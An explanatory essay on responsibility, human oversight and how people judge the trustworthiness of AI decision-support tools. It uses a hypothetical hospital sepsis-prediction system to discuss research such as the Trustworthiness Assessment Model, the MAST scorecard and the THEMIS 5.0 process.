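Nobody can give the patient a full explanation alone. The clinician can say that the estimate fell and that she believed it, but not why it fell. The developer can find out why only if the hospital recorded the input and the software version. The patient could ask for an investigation, but if nobody has told her that software was involved, she will probably assume that the clinician misjudged her condition.

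The clinician had causal power because she could have ordered antibiotics. She had no epistemic access to the fault, since only the number on the screen had changed. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she is therefore not morally responsible for relying on a corrupted estimate. She may still be responsible for a hasty examination, and she would be responsible for much more if she had ignored a notice about the analyser. If the hospital disciplines her but keeps the software running, she becomes its moral crumple zone and the next patient faces the same risk.

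Responsibility can be shared, so neither the managers' failure nor a careless examination excuses the other. The hospital could settle much of the question of responsibility before any accident by naming one person who must reapprove the software after each equipment change and who can switch it off. That person would meet both parts of the tracing condition, provided the developer told her what the software depended on.

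### When the AI alone is more accurate

Many people think that a human should make the decision even where the AI would make fewer mistakes. Suppose, for example, that a hospital treats 2,000 patients with infections a year, of whom 160 develop sepsis. Acting alone, the software would order antibiotics in time for 80 per cent of them, or 128. The clinicians, who see its estimates and make the decisions, treat 75 per cent in time, or 120. If both prescribe the same number of unnecessary antibiotics, leaving the decision to the clinicians means that eight fewer patients a year are treated in time, and those patients are owed a good reason for it.

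Legitimacy is one possible reason to keep a human involved in decisions. Green argues that public agencies owe part of their legitimacy to their ability to respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules cannot do. He also cites research in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by humans. However, participants in Ashoori and Weisz's scenarios rated the two almost equally. Green's argument also holds only if the clinician considers the individual instead of approving whatever the software proposes.

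A patient also needs to be able to contest the decision. Green criticises rights to human review after the event because they leave people who have already been harmed to seek a remedy, which may come slowly. In a case of sepsis, a review the following week would be too late to help. If the patient says that she has had a transplant, someone has to be there to listen and change the treatment. This is a strong reason to have a clinician within reach who has the power to override the decision, but it does not mean that the clinician must approve every order before it takes effect.

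The argument from accountability is that only a person can answer for a decision. But a clinician should answer only for what she could understand and control, and putting her name on the software's decisions makes her take the blame for failures she could not prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can control a system without deciding each case, as long as someone involved in designing or using it understands it and accepts responsibility for its effects. A medical director could answer for a policy of automatic treatment if she had tested it and could stop it.

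Green's own answer depends on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only human, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only human |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only human, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

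Predicting sepsis takes little discretion, because the patient either develops it or does not, but deciding how to treat it takes more. A frail patient near the end of her life may not want aggressive treatment, and a more accurate prediction cannot settle that for her. There is therefore a strong case for a human decision where patients' values differ, but a weak one where the clinician is only second-guessing a prediction that the software makes better. A hospital could let well-tested software order the first dose for high-risk patients who have not refused treatment, while the clinician makes all other decisions and can cancel the order.

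Average results can also hide the value of a human check during rare failures. In an ordinary month, the software acting alone would treat about 0.7 more patients in time than clinicians using it would. Suppose a fault cut the software's success rate to 30 per cent for a month, while clinicians who examined their patients still managed 60 per cent. With about 13 cases of sepsis a month, the software alone would treat four fewer patients in time, cancelling the gain from six ordinary months. If such faults happened more than about once every seven months, the clinicians would treat more patients in time overall. The hospital could change this result by having someone compare the software's estimates with patients' outcomes every week, so that a fault lasted days instead of a month.

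## How users, outsiders and formal assessments judge trustworthiness

A hospital that compares its software's estimates with patients' outcomes every week has good evidence about how much to rely on it, but most people who have to trust the software never see such evidence. A clinician judges it by what she sees on its screen and the last few cases she remembers, and a patient judges it mostly by the clinician. Researchers have tried to explain when these judgements are accurate, and some have designed scorecards and risk assessments to improve on them.

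### How a person arrives at a judgement

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, set out the steps that link a system's actual trustworthiness to a person's judgement of it. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model draws on psychologists' accounts of how people judge personality. People can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from signs such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. They judge trustworthiness, which is also not directly observable, from *cues*, which can be anything from a published accuracy figure to the manufacturer's logo.

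The model has four main concepts:

- *System characteristics* are the facts about the system, such as its accuracy on a given set of records.
- *Individual standards* are what a particular person requires of a system for a task.
- *Actual trustworthiness* is how far the characteristics meet those standards.
- *Perceived trustworthiness* is how far the person thinks they do.

Schlicker and colleagues compare a person's standards to a checklist. She ticks the requirements she believes the system meets, crosses out the ones she believes it fails, and leaves blank any she is unsure about.

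In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness depends on whose standards apply, but not on what anyone believes about the system. A novice might need software that is right 85 per cent of the time, while an expert who does better than that alone might need 95 per cent. Two people with the same standard can also get different results. If both want 90 per cent accuracy in recognising skin cancer, and the software achieves 95 per cent on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, it is trustworthy for a person with light skin but not for a person with dark skin. These standards work like Jacovi and colleagues' contract, except that each person has their own and may never have put it into words.

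### What makes a judgement accurate

A judgement is accurate when perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness. In the model, this depends on four conditions.

| Condition | Example on the ward | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the cue is related to actual trustworthiness | The share of septic patients the software warned about last month | A friendly, human-sounding voice, which a developer could add to any software |
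| Availability: the person has access to the cue | The hospital publishes that share | The developer keeps it secret |
| Detection: the person notices the cue | The figure is on the first screen she opens | The figure is behind a faint link that she never sees |
| Utilisation: the person interprets and weighs the cue correctly | She knows how many warnings are false alarms | She gives two mistakes last night more weight than a test on 10,000 patients |

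All four conditions have to hold for the same cue. Suppose the laboratory changes its equipment and the developer sends out a warning that this affects the estimates. Of the hospital's 100 clinicians, 80 receive the warning, 50 of those read it, and 30 of those understand it. The other 70 go on trusting the software as before. The hospital needs a better mailing list for the 20 who didn't receive the warning, a more prominent notice for the 30 who left it unread, and clearer wording for the 20 who read it without understanding it.

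Research that Schlicker and colleagues cite suggests that people often weigh cues badly. Laypeople's opinions of a system seem to depend more on a few personal experiences than on large-scale tests. Early errors also affect trust more than later ones. A clinician who sees two false alarms in her first week may therefore distrust the software more than a colleague who sees two in her tenth week.

A person can also use every available cue well and still be wrong. The clinician who believed the corrupted estimate of 6 per cent had no sign that anything had changed. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, her judgement of the software was *justified* but not accurate. They advise against accusing such people of poor calibration and would instead look for ways to make the missing cue available.

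In the model, a person trusts a system once its perceived trustworthiness passes a threshold, which is lower for naturally trusting people. Acting on that trust requires passing a second threshold, which rises with the risks. A clinician may therefore trust the software and still re-examine a patient, because a mistake could be fatal. Schlicker and colleagues give no formula for how people combine cues, but they expect that one cue can sometimes outweigh many others.

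Separating perceived trustworthiness from trust makes calibration easier to measure. A hospital could ask a clinician to estimate how many of every 100 septic patients its sepsis software warns about, instead of asking her to rate her trust in it. If she says 60 and the true figure is 80, her estimate is 20 too low.

The model is theoretical, and Schlicker and colleagues present no data of their own. They acknowledge that it will be hard to test because people may be unable to state their standards or may not know which cues they used.

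### From developer to patient

People who assess a system often produce cues for others. Schlicker and colleagues call information that comes straight from the system a *primary cue* and information that comes from someone else's assessment a *secondary cue*. Secondary cues are useful because they save time and because few clinicians could test the software themselves. But the people who provide them choose what to mention and judge by their own standards.

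For example, suppose the developer tests the sepsis software on 1,000 patients, of whom 80 develop sepsis. The software warns about 64 of these 80 and about 92 of the other 920. The news could then travel as follows:

1. The developer reports that the software is 89 per cent accurate, because it is right about 892 of the 1,000 patients. Software that never gave a warning would be 92 per cent accurate, but the brochure does not mention this.
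2. A certification body confirms the figure and awards a "trustworthy AI" label.
3. The hospital's managers, who want to reduce the cost of intensive care, see the label and buy the software.
4. The clinician reads "89 per cent accurate" and assumes that about nine in ten warnings are right. In fact, 64 of the 156 warnings are right, or 41 per cent.
5. The patient hears from the clinician that the computer is "right nine times out of ten" and agrees to the antibiotics.

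Nobody in this chain lies, yet the patient ends up with a false belief about the warning. Several parties seem to vouch for the software, but they all rely on the same test, so their agreement adds little evidence. Deliberate deception is also possible, and Schlicker and colleagues mention the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

Schlicker and colleagues' own example ends with the person who uses the system. They describe the process as a network because information can also travel back. For instance, a user's bug report may lower the developer's opinion of the software and prompt a fix. A patient's complaint could do the same if the hospital passed it on.

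Schlicker and colleagues are particularly wary of "trustworthy AI" labels, because people may assume that the certifier's standards match their own. They want such labels to come with a summary of the standards behind them. They also suggest putting an expiry date on some cues, such as performance figures. The 89 per cent figure, for example, could sensibly expire on the day the laboratory replaced its equipment.

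The most relevant cue for the patient is how many septic patients the clinician and the software together treat in time. Nobody in the chain measures this, so even a careful patient has to rely on weaker cues, such as a doctor's involvement in the decision.

### Trust in hybrid support

Kares, König and colleagues (*Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support*, 2023) tested how much people trust support from a human and an automated system working together. In their first experiment, 170 participants imagined managing recruitment for a company. They received a shortlist of 12 applicants from a pool of 52 men and 51 women, with a photograph and short profile of each shortlisted applicant. All 12 met the job requirements.

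The researchers told some participants that a human resources employee had drawn up the list, others that an automated system had, and the rest that the two had worked together. The list contained either equal numbers of men and women or mostly men. Participants accepted or rejected it, then rated its fairness, the trustworthiness of its source and their trust in that source. In the second experiment, 154 participants did the same with a shortlist of employees for bonus payments.

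The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Source of the shortlist | Recruitment, balanced list | Recruitment, mostly men | Bonuses, balanced list | Bonuses, mostly men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.92 | 2.46 | 3.35 | 2.80 |
| Human and automated system | 2.93 | 2.52 | 3.45 | 3.06 |
| Automated system | 2.20 | 1.94 | 2.80 | 2.38 |

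In both experiments, participants trusted hybrid support about as much as human support and clearly more than automated support, and they also rated it as more trustworthy than automated support. Participants did not prefer automation for bonuses, although Kares and colleagues had expected them to because bonuses seem to call for fixed rules. A mostly male list reduced trust, and this effect did not differ significantly between the three sources.

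Participants' decisions about the lists varied much less. In the recruitment experiment, they rejected 36 per cent of the human lists, 37 per cent of the hybrid lists and 39 per cent of the automated ones. For bonuses, they rejected 27, 30 and 22 per cent respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, so participants who reported less trust in automation still accepted automated lists about as often as the others.

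The finding that people trusted hybrid and human support equally is uncertain, because the confidence intervals allow for a moderate difference in either direction. For balanced recruitment lists, the interval runs from 0.46 points in favour of the human to 0.48 in favour of the hybrid. For bonuses, it runs from 0.44 in favour of the human to 0.64 in favour of the hybrid. Both experiments had fewer than the planned 191 participants. About two-thirds of participants were psychology students, and each participant made a single decision that had no real consequences.

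A more basic limitation is that the experiments measured whether people trusted hybrid support, not whether it deserved their trust. Participants learned nothing about how the employee and the system had worked together. The hybrid lists were no better than the others, so participants' extra trust came from being told that a human had taken part. To find out whether such trust was deserved, researchers would need to have real recruiters choose applicants with and without real software, then track how well the people hired did the job.

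Bisconti and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that human oversight makes a system seem more trustworthy. Kares and colleagues' results support this, although Ashoori and Weisz found almost no such effect in their written scenarios. Whether human involvement is a relevant cue depends on what the human does. Kares and colleagues share Green's concern that human involvement may shield a system from scrutiny.

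### What decision subjects and practitioners look for

The participants in these experiments took the role of decision-makers. Applicants might have judged the process differently. Kares and colleagues cite research by Gonzalez and others on how fair the procedure seemed to applicants, who rated hybrid selection about as fair as human selection and fairer than full automation.

A 2007 study by Arkes and others, cited by Kares and colleagues, found that patients thought less of doctors who used a computer to help with a diagnosis. Kares and colleagues found no such penalty for the human in their human-AI hybrid. They suggest that people may scrutinise a doctor's competence more closely because health decisions seem riskier, or that attitudes to computers may have changed since 2007.

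People who build and buy AI apply other standards. Schlicker and colleagues expect developers to look for stable performance and better results than existing systems, and managers to look for higher profits or lower costs. If a hospital asks all these groups whether they "trust" its sepsis software, they could give the same answer but mean different things. A patient might mean that the doctor seems competent, a developer that the test results are good, and a manager that the software will save money.

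Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, point out that priorities also differ between professions. Intelligence analysts may care most about data quality, and transport security staff about the quality of decisions at the checkpoint. The researchers add that some practitioners treat high trust ratings as proof that a technology is trustworthy. A supplier would make this mistake if it cited a survey of satisfied clinicians as evidence that its software was safe.

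### The MAST scorecard

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist for rating AI systems. It adapts nine criteria that the US intelligence community uses to judge reports by human analysts. The criteria include how well a system identifies its sources, conveys uncertainty and considers alternative answers. A rater scores the system from 1 to 4 on each criterion, for a total between 9 and 36.

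Salehi and colleagues tested whether high scores go together with trust. They recruited 177 experts and analysed data from 169 of them: 146 airport security officers and 23 intelligence analysts. For each of 80 pairs of photographs, the officers decided whether both showed the same person, then saw the software's answer and could change their own.

Half of the officers used a version designed to score highly on MAST. It showed the software's confidence, gave access to information about its training images and warned of expired identity documents. The other half used a basic version, which showed only whether the faces matched. The analysts used either a fuller or a basic version of a program that summarises documents, and then wrote a report on a fictional terrorist threat.

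| | Officers, fuller version | Officers, basic version | Analysts, fuller version | Analysts, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST score | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust (general questionnaire) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Perceived risk | 2.67 | 3.10 | 2.55 | 3.33 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score of 2.82 | Report score of 3.33 |

The fuller versions scored higher on MAST, and people who gave higher scores also reported more trust. MAST scores explained 31 to 37 per cent of the variation in trust among the officers and 58 to 61 per cent among the analysts, depending on the questionnaire. But average trust differed significantly between versions on only one of two questionnaires for the officers, and on neither for the much smaller group of analysts.

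Performance did not differ significantly between versions in either group. Officers with the fuller version took about two seconds longer on each pair and saw less risk in using the software. Because they were not reliably more accurate, this lower perceived risk could lead to overtrust.

The officers also seem to have done little better than the software alone. The software judged more than 95 per cent of the easy pairs and around 60 per cent of the difficult ones correctly. With 40 pairs of each kind, that works out at roughly 78 per cent overall, close to what officers achieved with either version.

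The link between MAST scores and trust may partly reflect a general liking for the software, because the same people gave both ratings in one session. The general trust questionnaire also mixes questions about trust with questions about trustworthiness and familiarity with the system, as Schlicker and colleagues note, so some overlap with a trustworthiness checklist is to be expected.

Salehi and colleagues did not test whether people's trust matched how well the software worked. In the published version of their study, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, they call the connection between MAST and trustworthiness or appropriate trust an open question.

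For a hospital, a high MAST score would mainly be evidence that the software provides relevant cues, such as how uncertain an estimate is. It would not show whether clinicians notice these cues or use them well. MAST has no criterion for the clinician's judgement or for how often the clinician and the software reach the right decision together.

### The THEMIS 5.0 process

The THEMIS 5.0 project's process lets users try out improvements to a system as well as scoring it. Fikardos and colleagues call it the Trustworthiness Optimisation Process and divide it into four stages.

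| Stage | What it takes in | What happens | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Information from managers, lawyers, technicians and users, including their preferences | Staff describe the system, its risks and possible remedies on structured "cards" | A documented system and a list of measures to apply |
| Assess | The cards, data and models | Staff calculate measures, such as differences in results between groups, and feed them into a risk assessment | A report on the system's weaknesses |
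| Explore | The report and the available remedies | Staff or software test remedies, drop those that break a requirement and rank the rest | A ranked list of remedies |
| Enhance | The ranked list | A human supervisor chooses a remedy, and staff apply it and monitor the results | An updated system, which may go through the process again |

Users' preferences affect the ranking through weights that add up to 1. Suppose that two remedies for the sepsis software have scores between 0 and 1 for catching sepsis and for avoiding needless antibiotics. Remedy A scores 0.9 and 0.5, and remedy B scores 0.7 and 0.8. An intensive-care doctor who gives catching sepsis a weight of 0.8 would prefer A:

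A: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

B: (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72

A specialist in antibiotic resistance who gives it a weight of only 0.3 would prefer B, by 0.77 to 0.62. Fikardos and colleagues use a more complex ranking method, but the weights have a similar role. The same software could receive different "improvements" in two hospitals if different people set the weights.

Fikardos and colleagues demonstrate the process on a public dataset from the 1994 US census. In their invented scenario, a bank predicts whether clients earn more than $50,000 a year and has to check for bias between men and women. Before there was a model, the best remedy was clearly to give some records more weight than others, which achieved the ideal value on both measures of fairness. The choice was harder once there was a model. The researchers excluded four remedies because they made the predictions too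 inaccurate, and the best of the rest depended on how the criteria were weighted.

The project's port, media institution and hospital helped shape the process. The hospital, for example, used several AI models in planning patients' treatment. But the numerical results come from the census data, so they do not show whether the process improved decisions at these three sites.

The demonstration measured only the bank's predictions, not what an employee decided to do with them. However, the process could also assess a person and an AI together, because Fikardos and colleagues allow any measure that produces a number. A hospital could add the share of septic patients whom its clinicians treat in time when using the software. It could also add remedies that change the work rather than the algorithm, such as giving clinicians more time for each warning.

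### Assessing risks with AI_TAF

In the Assess stage, the organisation chooses its own risk method. One option is AI_TAF, the risk-assessment framework that also calls for assessing the people involved. It takes into account how critical the system's use is, how mature the team responsible for it is and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. The assessment identifies the risks to trustworthiness that the organisation needs to reduce.

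Risk methods typically combine how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. For example, a hospital might rate the chance that new laboratory equipment corrupts the estimates as 3 out of 5 and the harm as 5 out of 5, for a risk of 15. If it appoints someone to retest the software after every change of equipment, the likelihood might fall to 1 and the risk to 5. Such scores help to set priorities, but their reliability depends on the judgements used to produce them.

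Because AI_TAF considers the team, it comes closer to assessing a hybrid system than a checklist for software alone does. A mature team is more likely to notice that the software needs retesting. But a team's maturity does not show what a particular clinician does when the software's estimate contradicts her examination.

### Optimising for users' preferences

Adapting a system to its users' preferences might make them trust it more without making it more trustworthy. In the experiments with shortlists and photographs, a mention of human involvement raised trust in a shortlist, and a more informative screen made software seem less risky without a significant gain in accuracy. If a hospital kept choosing whichever version of a system its clinicians liked best, their satisfaction might rise from 60 to 80 per cent while the share of septic patients treated in time stayed at 75 per cent.

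The THEMIS 5.0 process limits the influence of preferences. Before the final ranking, it removes remedies that break a requirement. The ranking uses measurements and risk levels rather than ratings of how much people like the system. A supervisor must then approve the remedy, and monitoring should show whether it works.

Schlicker and colleagues' model suggests a further defence of tailoring systems to their users. If trustworthiness depends on a person's standards, then fitting a system to those standards actually makes it more trustworthy for that person. For example, a clinician who would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed case is better served by software with a lower threshold for warnings.

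The requirements protect patients only if they cover the right things. If all of them concern the software, a new screen that leads clinicians to accept more wrong estimates could pass every test. Schlicker and colleagues also accept an awkward consequence of the appeal to standards, which is that people who lower their standards increase a system's actual trustworthiness for themselves. This is reasonable for someone who expected perfection, but, like the ISO definition, it gives no protection against low standards. If staff came to expect less, the patient's standards would stay the same and she would be no safer.

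A hospital could address much of this by setting a minimum for the results that clinicians and software achieve together, and by asking patients to help set it. Suppose clinicians treat 75 of every 100 septic patients in time with the current version of the software, 76 with a second version and 71 with a third, which they like best. A minimum of 75 would rule out the third version, and the clinicians could then choose between the other two.
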